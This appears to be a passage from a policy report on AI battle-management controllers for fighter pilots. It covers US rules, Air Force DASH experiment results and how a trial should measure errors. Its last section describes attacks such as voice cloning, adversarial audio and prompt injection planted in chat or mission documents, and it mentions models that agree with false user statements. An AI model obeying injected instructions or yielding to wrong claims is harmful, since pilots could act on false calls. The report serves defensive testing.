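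Congress has considered more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise covered systems, intervene or shut them down, and take manual control. The systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. A central repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would be especially useful for AI controllers because most wrong calls will not kill anyone. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department proposed cutting by two-thirds the same year.

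Analysts disagree about how much the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons need to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that chooses targets and directs forces should itself count as a weapon system. Its formal definition, though, covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would leave out a picture call to a human pilot. Elsewhere the paper would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That wording would easily cover Starsage, but it could also cover a program that forecasts the weather over a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead, on the grounds that people already confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

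A narrower change would deal with AI controllers more directly. The directive could require software that tells a pilot whether an aircraft is friend or foe to meet the testing, interface and training rules for semi-autonomous weapons, even if the software has no weapon of its own. These rules would not apply to counting aircraft at check-in.

Company policy is unlikely to fill the gap. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. It also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If the Pentagon keeps this policy, limits on an AI controller will have to come mainly from law, military rules and commanders.

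Hegseth announced the Pentagon's newest organization for autonomy, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' scattered drone programs together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The memo's deadlines concern the organization's commander, career fields and legal powers, and none reported so far deals with software that directs human pilots.

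### How much of the decision is really the pilot's

The argument for treating Starsage as an information system starts with the pilot's existing duty to refuse a forbidden shot. The pilot can also ask for a repeat, compare a call with the jet's own sensors or request a human controller. Human controllers already give picture calls without a second person approving them, and they make mistakes. If a computer makes fewer, requiring human approval could make pilots less safe, because a late warning can be as deadly as a wrong one. On this view, Starsage is closer to a radar display than to a weapon, because it reports where the enemy is and leaves the decision to the pilot.

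The opposing case depends on time and on what the pilot can see. A fighter directly over the bullseye might be flying east at 480 knots toward a group 40 miles away that is coming straight at it at the same speed. They close at 16 miles a minute, so the group reaches the default threat range of 35 miles in about 19 seconds. The spoken picture takes eight to ten of those seconds, which leaves the pilot about ten to fly the jet, choose a response, coordinate with the rest of the flight and check the call. Asking for a human controller would probably use up that time before the controller had looked at the tracks.

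If the software gets the number or position of aircraft wrong, the pilot may see the error on the jet's own radar. A wrong identification is harder to catch, because nobody can see what kind of aircraft is 40 miles away, and the pilot's Link 16 display may show the same faulty track that the software used.

The argument that the decision stays with the pilot is therefore fairly strong when the AI gives positions and numbers, but weak when it calls an aircraft "hostile". A pilot may have the authority to refuse a shot but lack the information to know that refusing is right. The 1994 pilots fired even though they had more to go on than a spoken label, including an electronic check and a look at the helicopters.

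If an F-16 pilot shot down a friendly aircraft after such a call from Starsage, investigators would consider the pilot who fired, the battle manager who was supervising and did not interrupt, the commander who allowed Starsage to use the word, the officials who accepted the software for service, and Raft, which wrote it. Software cannot face a court-martial, so either someone else would bear a human controller's share of the responsibility, or no one would.

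Under the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive reproduces, personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. That rules out blaming the machine but leaves open which person is responsible. A supervisor responsible for eight channels could make Wang's argument about training and tools, and would have a good case if a commander had told them to monitor more speech than one person can follow.

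Commanders could settle much of this before takeoff in the mission's special instructions, which already set out who may authorize an engagement. They could also name the person who answers for any identity the software announces, limit how many agents that person supervises, and tell pilots which words a human has approved. Pilots would then know whether a human had checked a "hostile" call. After an accident, an investigator with the audio, the tracks and the time of each approval could find out whether the supervisor had seen the call and how many other calls were waiting at that moment.

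## What the Air Force's experiments with AI battle-management tools found

No error figures are public for Starsage's work with fighter pilots, but the Air Force has released some for other AI tools. Since spring 2025 it has held two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers work through simulated combat with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then write programs to help them, and the battle managers try again with the new software. These programs recommend actions, weapons or plans to people at a console. Most of the published results are favorable, and nearly all come from Air Force press releases or from officers who run the experiments.

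### The thirteen decisions

Each DASH covers one small part of battle management. The parts come from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall and others in the Air Force began developing in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 functions. Each function consists of one decision and the information needed to make it. Thirteen of the 52 belong to battle management.

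The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to the first DASH, calls the Transformational Model a "functional description" of decision-making. It is a specification, and companies write software to carry out one of its functions at a time. The model is not itself an AI system, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described it as one.

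The first three experiments each tested one function. To see how the functions fit together, suppose an enemy missile battery turns on its radar near the route of the bombers that Hatchet and Lancer are escorting.

| Function | The decision | For the missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | Which actions are possible, desirable and permitted, and until when | Destroy it or jam it before the bombers come within its range at 1450 |
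| Match effectors | Which weapon or other means best suits the action | A ranked list: a fighter with radar-homing missiles, a destroyer's cruise missile, the Static jammers |
| Generate battle courses of action | What else has to happen, and in what order | Refuel the fighter, jam a second radar, fire at 1445, get every aircraft home |

The first function produces a "battle effect", the Air Force's term for a desired change in a particular thing, with a time window and limits such as the rules of engagement. An Air Force official gave Breaking Defense the example of turning a tank into a "non-tank".

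Dividing the job this way lets evaluators score the answers. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reported that when Air Force analysts observed major headquarters, they could describe how command and control worked there but could not tell whether it was any good. When the question and the kind of answer are defined, evaluators can count the opportunities a crew spotted or missed, time each decision and check it for errors. The Air Force Research Laboratory planned to measure all of these, as well as the human operator's confidence in the result.

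Battle managers, however, seldom make one decision at a time. While Anvil deals with the missile battery, Hatchet 3 may run low on fuel and a new group may appear to the north. A program that handles one function well may still be little help if its user has to keep switching between it and everything else. Zall told DefenseScoop he was not sure the model had transformed the Air Force's modernization work yet, and described it as a theory that lets the service experiment.

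The Air Force had tried the model before DASH. In *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Brown describes a sprint at Nellis in September 2024 in which airmen and companies used it to generate courses of action. Brown calls the results promising but gives no numbers.

### DASH 1: spotting what can be done

The first DASH took place in April 2025 and covered "perceive actionable entity". Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers worked with US and Canadian battle managers (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Deb Henley writes for the public affairs office of the 505th Command and Control Wing, and her releases are the official record of the series.

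The battle managers first fought a simulated battle without the new software, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with it. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team in charge of DASH, said that average decision time fell "seven-fold" with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said its errors were "on par with human error". He called this an initial analysis, and no fuller one appears to be public.

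Practice could explain part of the gain, because the run with software always came second. The Air Force Research Laboratory scheduled the first run for 31 March, an optional one for 7 April and the final runs for 8 to 10 April. By the final runs, the battle managers knew the kind of scenario they would face and had spent days explaining their work to programmers. The software run came second because the developers needed to watch the first run to learn what to build. But a second crew could have repeated the exercise without software at the end, which would have shown how much people improve with practice alone. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster by itself, but it might raise a fourfold gain to sevenfold.

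Cannon's figures also differ in what they measure, since the decision time is for people using software and the counts of problems and solutions are for the software itself. A crew that receives three times as many valid options does not necessarily act on three times as many.

"On par" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the error rate or the number of errors. If people gave ten answers and one was wrong, software with the same error rate and three times as many valid answers would give 30 answers, three of them wrong. Its users would have more good options but also more bad ones to weed out.

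### Raft's 99%

The 99% success rate credited to Starsage comes from Raft's own announcement about DASH 1 and refers to identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds. Starsage worked with a second Raft product to take in simulated radar, data-link, chat and voice feeds, identify threats, generate battle effects and task friendly aircraft under human oversight. Tasking aircraft goes beyond anything Fox News reported from the August test with fighter pilots.

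Raft does not define "success". It could mean that Starsage found the formation, that it produced some response, or that experts judged the response correct. The company also does not give the number of formations, so readers cannot tell how much chance affected the rate.

The claim also covers only hostile formations. A program that labeled every aircraft hostile would identify 100% of the enemy, so the figure is hard to interpret without the number of friendly or civilian aircraft that Starsage misidentified. That number matters at least as much as the one Raft published, because a controller's "hostile" call can clear a pilot to shoot.

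Raft's two-second figure has similar gaps. Raft does not say whether it is an average or a maximum, or whether timing started when the aircraft first appeared in the feed or when Starsage already had a settled track. It also gives no human crew's time for comparison.

According to Raft, Starsage also "adapted algorithms in real time based on operator feedback". That is a sensible way to improve a prototype, but the 99% score is harder to trust if the developers corrected the program on the same scenarios that produced it. Raft says the Air Force evaluated its products for speed, accuracy, completeness and operator confidence. The Air Force has not published scores for individual companies, and in its summary of DASH 1 it claims only that the AI tools made errors similar to those people made. Raft and the Air Force could both be right if Raft's software did better than the rest or if they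 were counting different errors.

### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

The second DASH, in July 2025, used the "match effectors" function. Six companies and Air Force programmers took part, and the Air Force asked reporters not to name the companies. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* has the best account, because its reporter watched part of the event.

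In the scenario, friendly aircraft had to enter enemy territory, bomb targets or shoot down aircraft, and leave. The battle managers could also call on Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, said that matching these resources to a task takes time because one task may need a weapon on one aircraft, a different weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. When a tasking arrived, the software produced a ranked list of options, often with explanations. Battle managers tried the software in 45-minute simulations and told the developers what to change.

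Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

It is unclear how much faster the software was than people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that runs DASH, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a battle manager, said the process had taken about ten minutes without the software. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, later gave reporters a third comparison, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) includes a fourth, derived from Claude's.

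| Basis of the comparison | People | Software | Software faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund's statement | Not given | Not given | 16 times |
| Carranza's estimate against the official release | About 10 minutes | Under 10 seconds | More than 60 times |
| General Claude, time for the whole set of plans | 16 minutes for 3 | 8 seconds for 10 | 120 times |
| Breaking Defense, time per plan | 5.3 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 400 times |

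The figures may refer to different tools, problems or definitions of a finished answer, and the Air Force has not reconciled them. Each shows that the software was much faster, but an exact multiple from DASH 2 is hard to interpret without its source.

The figure of 6,000 solutions requires even more careful interpretation. It comes to about 300 solutions per problem, and a battle manager who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to read those for one problem. The ranking therefore matters far more than the quantity, since a good option at number 40 is little help if the first three are bad. The Air Force did not publish how often the top-ranked option was valid.

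It reported that software and people had similar error rates, and that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said a single correction to that company's algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%, but this was a projection, not a result from the exercise.

### The errors in DASH 2

The official DASH 2 release, published on 19 September 2025, said little about mistakes. Four days later, at the Air & Space Forces Association's annual conference, General Claude said the software had produced more plans in less time, but "they weren't necessarily completely viable". He expected that a human would have to check them "for the foreseeable future".

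His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that sent an infrared-guided weapon against a target in cloudy weather. Infrared seekers detect heat, which cloud can hide. The weapon and target are real and the aircraft can carry the weapon, so the plan looks fine to anyone who does not consider the weather. The software left out a factor but invented nothing, so the headline's "hallucinations" is the wrong word. Breaking Defense pointed out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

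During the event, Mohan had also noticed that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a particular message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force could organize its data better. The companies had trouble combining the different data sources, and one team told DefenseScoop that it would help if the Air Force released the data when it asks for proposals.

General Claude also blamed the schedule. He said that two weeks did not give developers enough time to build in "all the checks and balances", and that software for real use would take longer. His account does not necessarily contradict the official claim that people and software made errors at similar rates, because tired people under time pressure also fail to account for clouds. But a supervisor used to human mistakes may not look for the ones that software makes.

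### DASH 3: writing the whole plan

The third DASH, in September 2025, focused on the function "generate battle courses of action", which starts from a weapon already matched to a target and adds everything else the mission needs. According to the solicitation, as reproduced on BidNet Direct, a website that lists government contracts, the result is a web of events that also has to account for where every participant ends up afterwards.

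Six companies and the Air Force's programmers again supplied the software, and operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The operators worked on some ordinary problems, such as planning an airstrike or finding another base for aircraft whose own had been damaged. They also faced much less familiar ones, such as gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

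*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce options, and that evaluators judged 48% of those options viable and tactically valid. For the best tool, the figure was 97%. The software could produce plans in under a minute, accounting for fuel, timing, risk and routes. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund then said his team had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations but not the other services' equipment. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

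The data was also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally work with classified figures on real weapons. The experiment used unclassified approximations because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months. The people and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets. People forgot or misremembered parts of it when they had to decide quickly, but the computer "does not forget," Ohlund said.

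Before timing began, developers at the company behind the 97% had also put all the briefing's data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something their program could use. The comparison between 19 minutes and less than one leaves out this extensive preparation. In a real campaign, staff amend the plans and special instructions every day, so somebody or some other program would have to keep redoing the preparation.

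Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps.

Some of these caveats matter less because, in war, inexperienced people also work on unfamiliar problems under stress. The human score of 48% may therefore be a fair measure of how a real crew would do in those conditions. Ohlund wanted the stress for that reason. But DASH 3 did not measure how accurate battle managers are at their everyday job.

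The comparison is also flawed because it sets the best of several tools against typical people. The Air Force has published no score for the average tool or the best human crew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who was skeptical at first, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Her opinion was favorable, but it suggests that people using the tools still had plenty to correct.

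### MASH and the 2026 DASH

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Six companies and the military programmers again took part, and Space Force officers worked alongside Air Force battle managers. One company's program might identify the possible actions, a second company's would match weapons to them, and a third's would write the plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software, which it calls an orchestrator, that passed data between the programs.

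Connecting the programs is an advance on testing them separately, but an error in one program can carry over to the next. A perfect plan to destroy the missile battery is useless if the first program misread the rules of engagement and they forbid the attack.

The only performance figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. He said that a week earlier a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes per tasking. His team had had a week's practice by then, so the doubt about DASH 1 applies here too. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the event, reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans during the second week and credited the cooperation between developers and operators.

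Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still going on and that early trends matched the previous experiments on speed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). He gave no error rates, and none appear to have been published since. They would be especially useful for MASH, because errors had more opportunity to build up in it than in the other experiments.

The next DASH was due to run from 13 to 23 July 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026) asked for software for a fourth function, "posture and sustain assets", which means deciding where to place aircraft and other forces and how to keep them ready. It offered each company at most $36,000, so these tools are closer to quick prototypes than to products in development.

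Henley (2026) reported on what was probably this event on 8 September. According to the full release, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. New software from the laboratory assessed each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, so everyone could see the effect immediately. Ohlund said the experiment had focused on game theory, with ambiguous problems that had no perfect answer. The release doesn't include results from these assessments.

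Problems without a perfect answer are more realistic but harder to score. Two experienced officers can disagree about whether to risk a tanker to save a strike, so the percentage of plans rated "valid" can depend on who judges them.

### Why the results differ

When Breaking Defense reported the 97% figure from DASH 3, it contrasted the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. The errors it had reported four months earlier came from DASH 2, an experiment in the same program held two months before DASH 3. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap in results.

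The simplest explanation for the difference between the scores is which tool the Air Force chose to describe. The 70% belonged to one company in DASH 2, and the 97% to the best performer in DASH 3. If the Air Force had published the best score in July and a weaker one in September, the software might seem to have got worse. The scores are also unstable. According to Ohlund, a single correction to one program would apparently have raised its score from 70% to more than 90%.

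Preparation probably mattered a lot. In July, companies struggled to combine the Air Force's data, and in September the most successful company had reworked all of it. General Claude told The War Zone that many of the companies had also continued from one experiment to the next, so they had more experience of what battle managers wanted.

Weather is a less obvious difference. General Claude's example of a bad plan depended on cloud, but Henley reported that the simulations in the DASH series did not fully include weather. In DASH 3, staff added its effects by hand, through events such as a closed airfield or a delay. So a program could score well even if its plans relied on infrared seekers that cloud would block. The 97% figure is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error that worried General Claude.

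The tasks differed as well, and the Air Force has not published the standard evaluators used to judge whether answers were valid in any of the experiments. It also has not said whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. Officers who know that a computer wrote a plan may read it more suspiciously, or more generously if their own unit is running the experiment.

Every published accuracy figure dates from 2025. AI models have improved quickly since then, and today's would probably do better on the same problems, especially at turning a messy briefing into usable data. No one can say how much better until the Air Force releases error rates from 2026.

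### From planning to talking

The DASH results are most relevant to tasks like replacing Lancer 4, the fighter that failed to arrive in the earlier example. Finding another jet with enough fuel and the right missiles is close to the matching problem in DASH 2, and taking it from its own mission without ruining that mission is a DASH 3 problem. If software ranked the candidates in ten seconds, Anvil would still have most of a ten-minute delay to check the first choice and get approval. Even if three in ten suggestions were invalid, the software would probably save time, because Anvil could reject a bad one before any pilot heard it. This is the best available support for Mishra's claim about minutes and seconds.

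Talking a pilot through a fight leaves much less room for checking the AI's answers. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programs, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses of AI, where people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. A battle manager at a console can have that idea, but a pilot asks for the picture because he or she doesn't know it, and may have about ten seconds to use the answer. An error rate that could be tolerable in Anvil's list of suggestions would be dangerous in spoken directions to a pilot.

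A controller's job also differs from a DASH problem, which ends with a plan. The controller has to keep describing aircraft that move eight miles a minute, remember what each pilot has already heard and notice when somebody has misunderstood. None of the Air Force's published scores covers misheard speech or a long exchange with a pilot, although Raft says its software took in a voice feed at DASH 1.

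The civil air traffic study by Ghazanfari and colleagues did test long exchanges, and its conclusions were much less favorable. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.31 out of 1 for how closely its wording matched the real controller's. A correct instruction in different words would also lose points, so the score is not an accuracy rate. But the researchers judged the models far too unreliable for safety-critical use. They recommended keeping them outside the control loop, where they could draft routine transmissions for a human, help run training simulators or check recordings.

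## What a trial of an AI controller would have to measure

Officials deciding whether an AI controller is fit for use should judge each of its tasks separately, because software that reliably counts aircraft at check-in may still be unsafe to use for declaring an aircraft hostile. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes task-based certification among its methods. The single picture call reported from the August 2025 test would count as one observation for one task.

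### What to score

Evaluators can score a call only if they know where every aircraft really was, what the rules of engagement allowed and what the pilot asked. A thorough trial would use at least these measures:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing groups | Count the groups the software missed, invented, merged or split |
| Wrong identity | Count each kind of mistake separately, above all friendly aircraft called "hostile" |
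| Position error | Distance between the spoken position and the true one when the call ends |
| Delay | Time from the end of the request to the start and end of the answer |
| Unanswered requests | Share with no answer within a set time, plus answers to requests nobody made |
| Hand-overs to a person | Share of necessary hand-overs made, and share of hand-overs that were necessary |
| Mission outcome | Friendly losses, friendly fire, targets destroyed, aircraft home |

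Position error depends on when the evaluator measures it. If the software chooses its words, waits four seconds for a gap on the frequency and speaks for ten, an enemy aircraft flying at 480 knots has moved almost two miles by the end of the call, even though the log shows that the position matched the radar perfectly when the software chose its words.

The slowest answers matter more than the average delay. Software that answers 99 requests in two seconds and one in a minute averages under three seconds. Evaluators should also measure the lag on the voice line. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that two-way voice communication gets sharply worse as this lag approaches 200 milliseconds.

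A trial would have to measure both the share of requests needing a person that the software hands over and the share of its hand-overs that are unnecessary. If 10 of 100 requests need a person, and the software hands over 20 requests including 8 of those 10, it has caught 80% of the requests that needed a person, but 60% of its hand-overs were unnecessary. The second figure is needed because software that handed over everything would catch all 10 but leave a person to handle all 100.

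A badly chosen performance target can also make software worse. The same guidebook describes a chemical-agent detector whose developers are rewarded only for detecting attacks. Training then penalizes missed attacks so heavily that the detector may produce too many false alarms to be usable. A controller rewarded only for finding enemies would likewise learn to label aircraft hostile too readily.

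Good scores on individual calls do not guarantee a good mission. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. An agent could give accurate calls so often that pilots missed each other's targeting claims. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration.

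### Why one average misleads

Suppose friendly and enemy aircraft are close together in 2% of calls. A program that gets 80% of those calls and 99.5% of the others right would score 99.1% overall, but it would be wrong in one in five of the situations where a mistake is most likely to kill a friendly pilot.

A random sample would include few of those situations. Among 1,000 calls, only about 20 would involve mixed aircraft, and getting all 20 right would show only that the error rate in such cases is probably below 14%. Evaluators should deliberately include many more of these cases, report them separately and set a stricter error limit for them. They can still calculate an overall error rate by weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs in real missions.

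Machine learning systems may also fail under conditions that fall between the ones testers have checked. A program might group aircraft correctly when they are two or four miles apart, but fail at three. The Department of Defense warns that standard designed experiments, which estimate performance between tested points, tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are. Its AI guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately, with "red teams" that use each result to search for the next failure.

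A trial should keep red-team results separate from results in normal use. If a red team finds 12 dangerous errors in 100 attempts, that does not mean the error rate in normal use is 12%, because the team was trying to cause errors. But one reproducible case in which the system calls a friendly jet "hostile" may be reason enough to stop the trial and fix the software.

### How many calls a trial needs

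If the true error rate is *p* and calls are independent, the chance of *n* calls without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, the chance of 300 correct calls in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trial with no errors in 300 calls therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls without an error.

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about one wrong call every two hours for the eight agents in the earlier supervision example. That rate could be tolerable for small position errors, but not for calling friendly aircraft "hostile".

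Calls from one mission are not independent, because they share pilots, radios, weather, tracks and software settings. If the software has loaded the wrong bullseye, every bullseye position it gives in that mission will be wrong. An early mistake can also stay in a language model's conversation history and affect later replies.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of calls by the "design effect":

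design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of calls per mission, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a mission are correlated. At 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 all the calls in a mission are right or wrong together. With 20 calls per mission and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 300 calls come from 15 missions and carry about as much information as 103 independent ones, so the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to almost 3%. If ρ is 1, the 300 calls are equivalent to only 15 independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of missions that go wrong is 18%.

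| What the trial has to show | Independent calls | Missions of 20 calls, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1%, with no errors | 299 | About 43 |
| Below 0.1%, with no errors | 2,995 | About 430 |
| Below 0.1%, with one error | About 4,740 | About 690 |
| Below 0.01%, with no errors | About 30,000 | About 4,300 |
| A difference between 1% and 2% | About 2,300 on each side | About 340 on each side |
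| A difference between 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 on each side | About 3,400 on each side |

The first four rows use 95% confidence. The last two use a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the trial would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

Evaluators would have to estimate ρ from earlier trials that produced some errors, because they can't tell whether errors cluster from a trial that had none. The missions would also have to differ, because replaying one recording 300 times to a program with fixed rules tests only one case.

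Requiring a perfect score can fail a good program. A program with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, would still make at least one error in 2,995 calls about a quarter of the time. A longer trial that allows a few errors is less likely to fail good software, provided the evaluators fix the length and the number of errors allowed before they start. If the developer could repeat a short trial until the program passed, the pass would be very little evidence that the program met the limit.

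### Testing people on the same scenarios

Without human results for comparison, nobody can tell whether a 1% error rate reflects poor software or a hard test. Qualified battle managers should therefore work through the same scenarios, with their usual equipment, the same data and the same time to prepare. Half the pilots should fly with the AI first and half with a human first, so that practice helps the AI and the humans equally. The scorers should read transcripts that do not reveal whether the controller was the AI or a human.

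A small trial can make AI and human controllers look equal when they are not. With 200 calls on each side, error rates of 1% and 2% would produce about two and four errors, a difference that often arises by chance. A claim like the Air Force's "on par with human error", made after the first DASH experiment, should come with the number of calls and the margin of uncertainty.

Giving people and software identical scenarios can reduce the number of calls needed if they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Suppose one side is wrong in 1% of cases, the other in 2%, and both in 0.5%. A paired comparison then needs about 1,570 cases, instead of 2,300 separate calls on each side. If their errors are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number needed.

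### From recordings to live flights

In a sensible trial, evaluators would start by playing radio calls and sensor data from recorded missions to the software and comparing its answers with the aircraft's true positions. This is the only stage that could cheaply provide thousands of calls, including rare failures from past exercises. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI, requires independent test data that developers never see and that contains unfamiliar cases.

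Recorded pilots, however, cannot react to the software. If it wrongly reports two groups, the pilot on the recording still responds to the human controller's correct report of one. The software also gets an unfair advantage if its conversation history contains the human's correct replies instead of its own.

No published standard sets pass marks for an AI air controller. A reasonable standard for this stage would require the AI to label no friendly aircraft "hostile" in the equivalent of 3,000 independent identity calls, and to keep its rate of other errors within a fixed margin above the human rate. It would also require the developers to explain every dangerous error before the trial moved on.

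In simulators, pilots can ask the AI to repeat a call, misunderstand it, act on it or demand a human controller. Evaluators can simulate a friendly-fire accident and count how many planted errors the pilots and the supervisor catch. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires evaluators to consider whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

Simulator results may not carry over to real aircraft. DOT&E wants statistical comparisons between simulation predictions and physical test results. The AI should pass this stage only if crews using it do no worse than crews with human controllers, and if a pilot who asks for a person gets a useful answer within a set time.

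The next step would be live flights in which the AI receives the real radio and radar data and records what it would have said, while pilots hear only the human controller. This would expose the software to real static and sensor errors without its answers putting pilots at risk. But the AI could not ask a pilot to repeat a request, and it would hear the human's answers on the same frequency. It would have to log each reply before the human spoke, and even then it might copy the human's names for groups of aircraft in later calls.

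The error rates in live flights should be within the limits and close to what the simulator predicted. If the simulator predicted 1% and the live flights produced 4%, evaluators would have to correct the simulator and repeat the simulator stage, because the earlier pass would be weak evidence of how the controller performs in flight.

The AI should speak to pilots in flight only after that, in training missions without live missiles and with a human controller ready to take over. The human would need a separate radio and, as far as possible, independent sensor data. For systems that switch between an AI model and a backup, the Department of Defense's AI guidebook says testers should check that the monitor can detect when the AI is unreliable, that the switch is fast enough and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers should also check attention, fatigue, response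 time and bias.

Evaluators must score what the AI said even when the human corrected it in time, or a good supervisor will make poor software look safe. Live flights are also too few to establish a very low error rate. Twenty missions with 20 calls each, all without an error, would show only that the rate is below about 2% if ρ is 0.1. Passing this stage could justify limited use of the AI for the tasks tested, with the human still in place, but most of the evidence about rare errors would have to come from the recordings and simulators.

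### Testing under attack and when equipment fails

An enemy will try to make the controller fail, so each stage needs deliberately bad conditions. For radio jamming, evaluators can add recorded interference at increasing levels until the software can no longer interpret the pilots' calls. The software should then ask the pilot to repeat the call or hand over to a person rather than guess. Overlapping calls need a separate test because the software can turn two clear voices into a fluent transcript that mixes both requests.

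Evaluators could use false tracks to test whether the software accepts every track as accurate. They could add decoys, duplicate a real aircraft or attach a friendly jet's identity to an enemy. The software might not have enough data to determine which source is right, but it should detect when two sources disagree and avoid calling the aircraft "hostile" until someone has resolved the conflict.

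Voice-cloning software can imitate a pilot from a recording, so a familiar voice doesn't reliably prove identity. An impostor might ask an AI controller for the tactical picture or report that a flight has left. Evaluators should measure how many impostors the system accepts and how many genuine pilots it rejects, including those who sound different because they are breathing hard. They should also test whether pilots can recognize an imitation of the AI's voice, which an enemy could copy just as easily. A coded challenge would be safer than a voice match, but it takes time on the radio.

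Researchers have also caused speech recognizers to transcribe different words by making small changes to the audio that a person hears as faint noise. More recent work has attacked language models that take in speech directly. Such attacks are often easiest when the attacker can feed an audio file directly into the model, and a real radio may distort the changes enough to make the attack fail. Evaluators therefore need to try these attacks over the actual radio equipment.

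Language models can also treat information as instructions. A chat message or an amended mission document might contain an instruction to ignore an earlier rule, and a vulnerable model may follow it. Testers can check for this safely by planting a harmless instruction in each data source and seeing whether it changes the next call.

A language model can go wrong in a similar way without an enemy. O'Brien (2025) warns in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a survey of test methods for military systems, that training can make models too ready to agree with their users. She suggests testing them with prompts that contain a false statement or have no available answer. To test an AI controller, a pilot could say "confirm single group" when there are two, or ask about an area the radar cannot see. The controller should correct the pilot in the first case and say it doesn't know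 in the second. Evaluators can also ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it.

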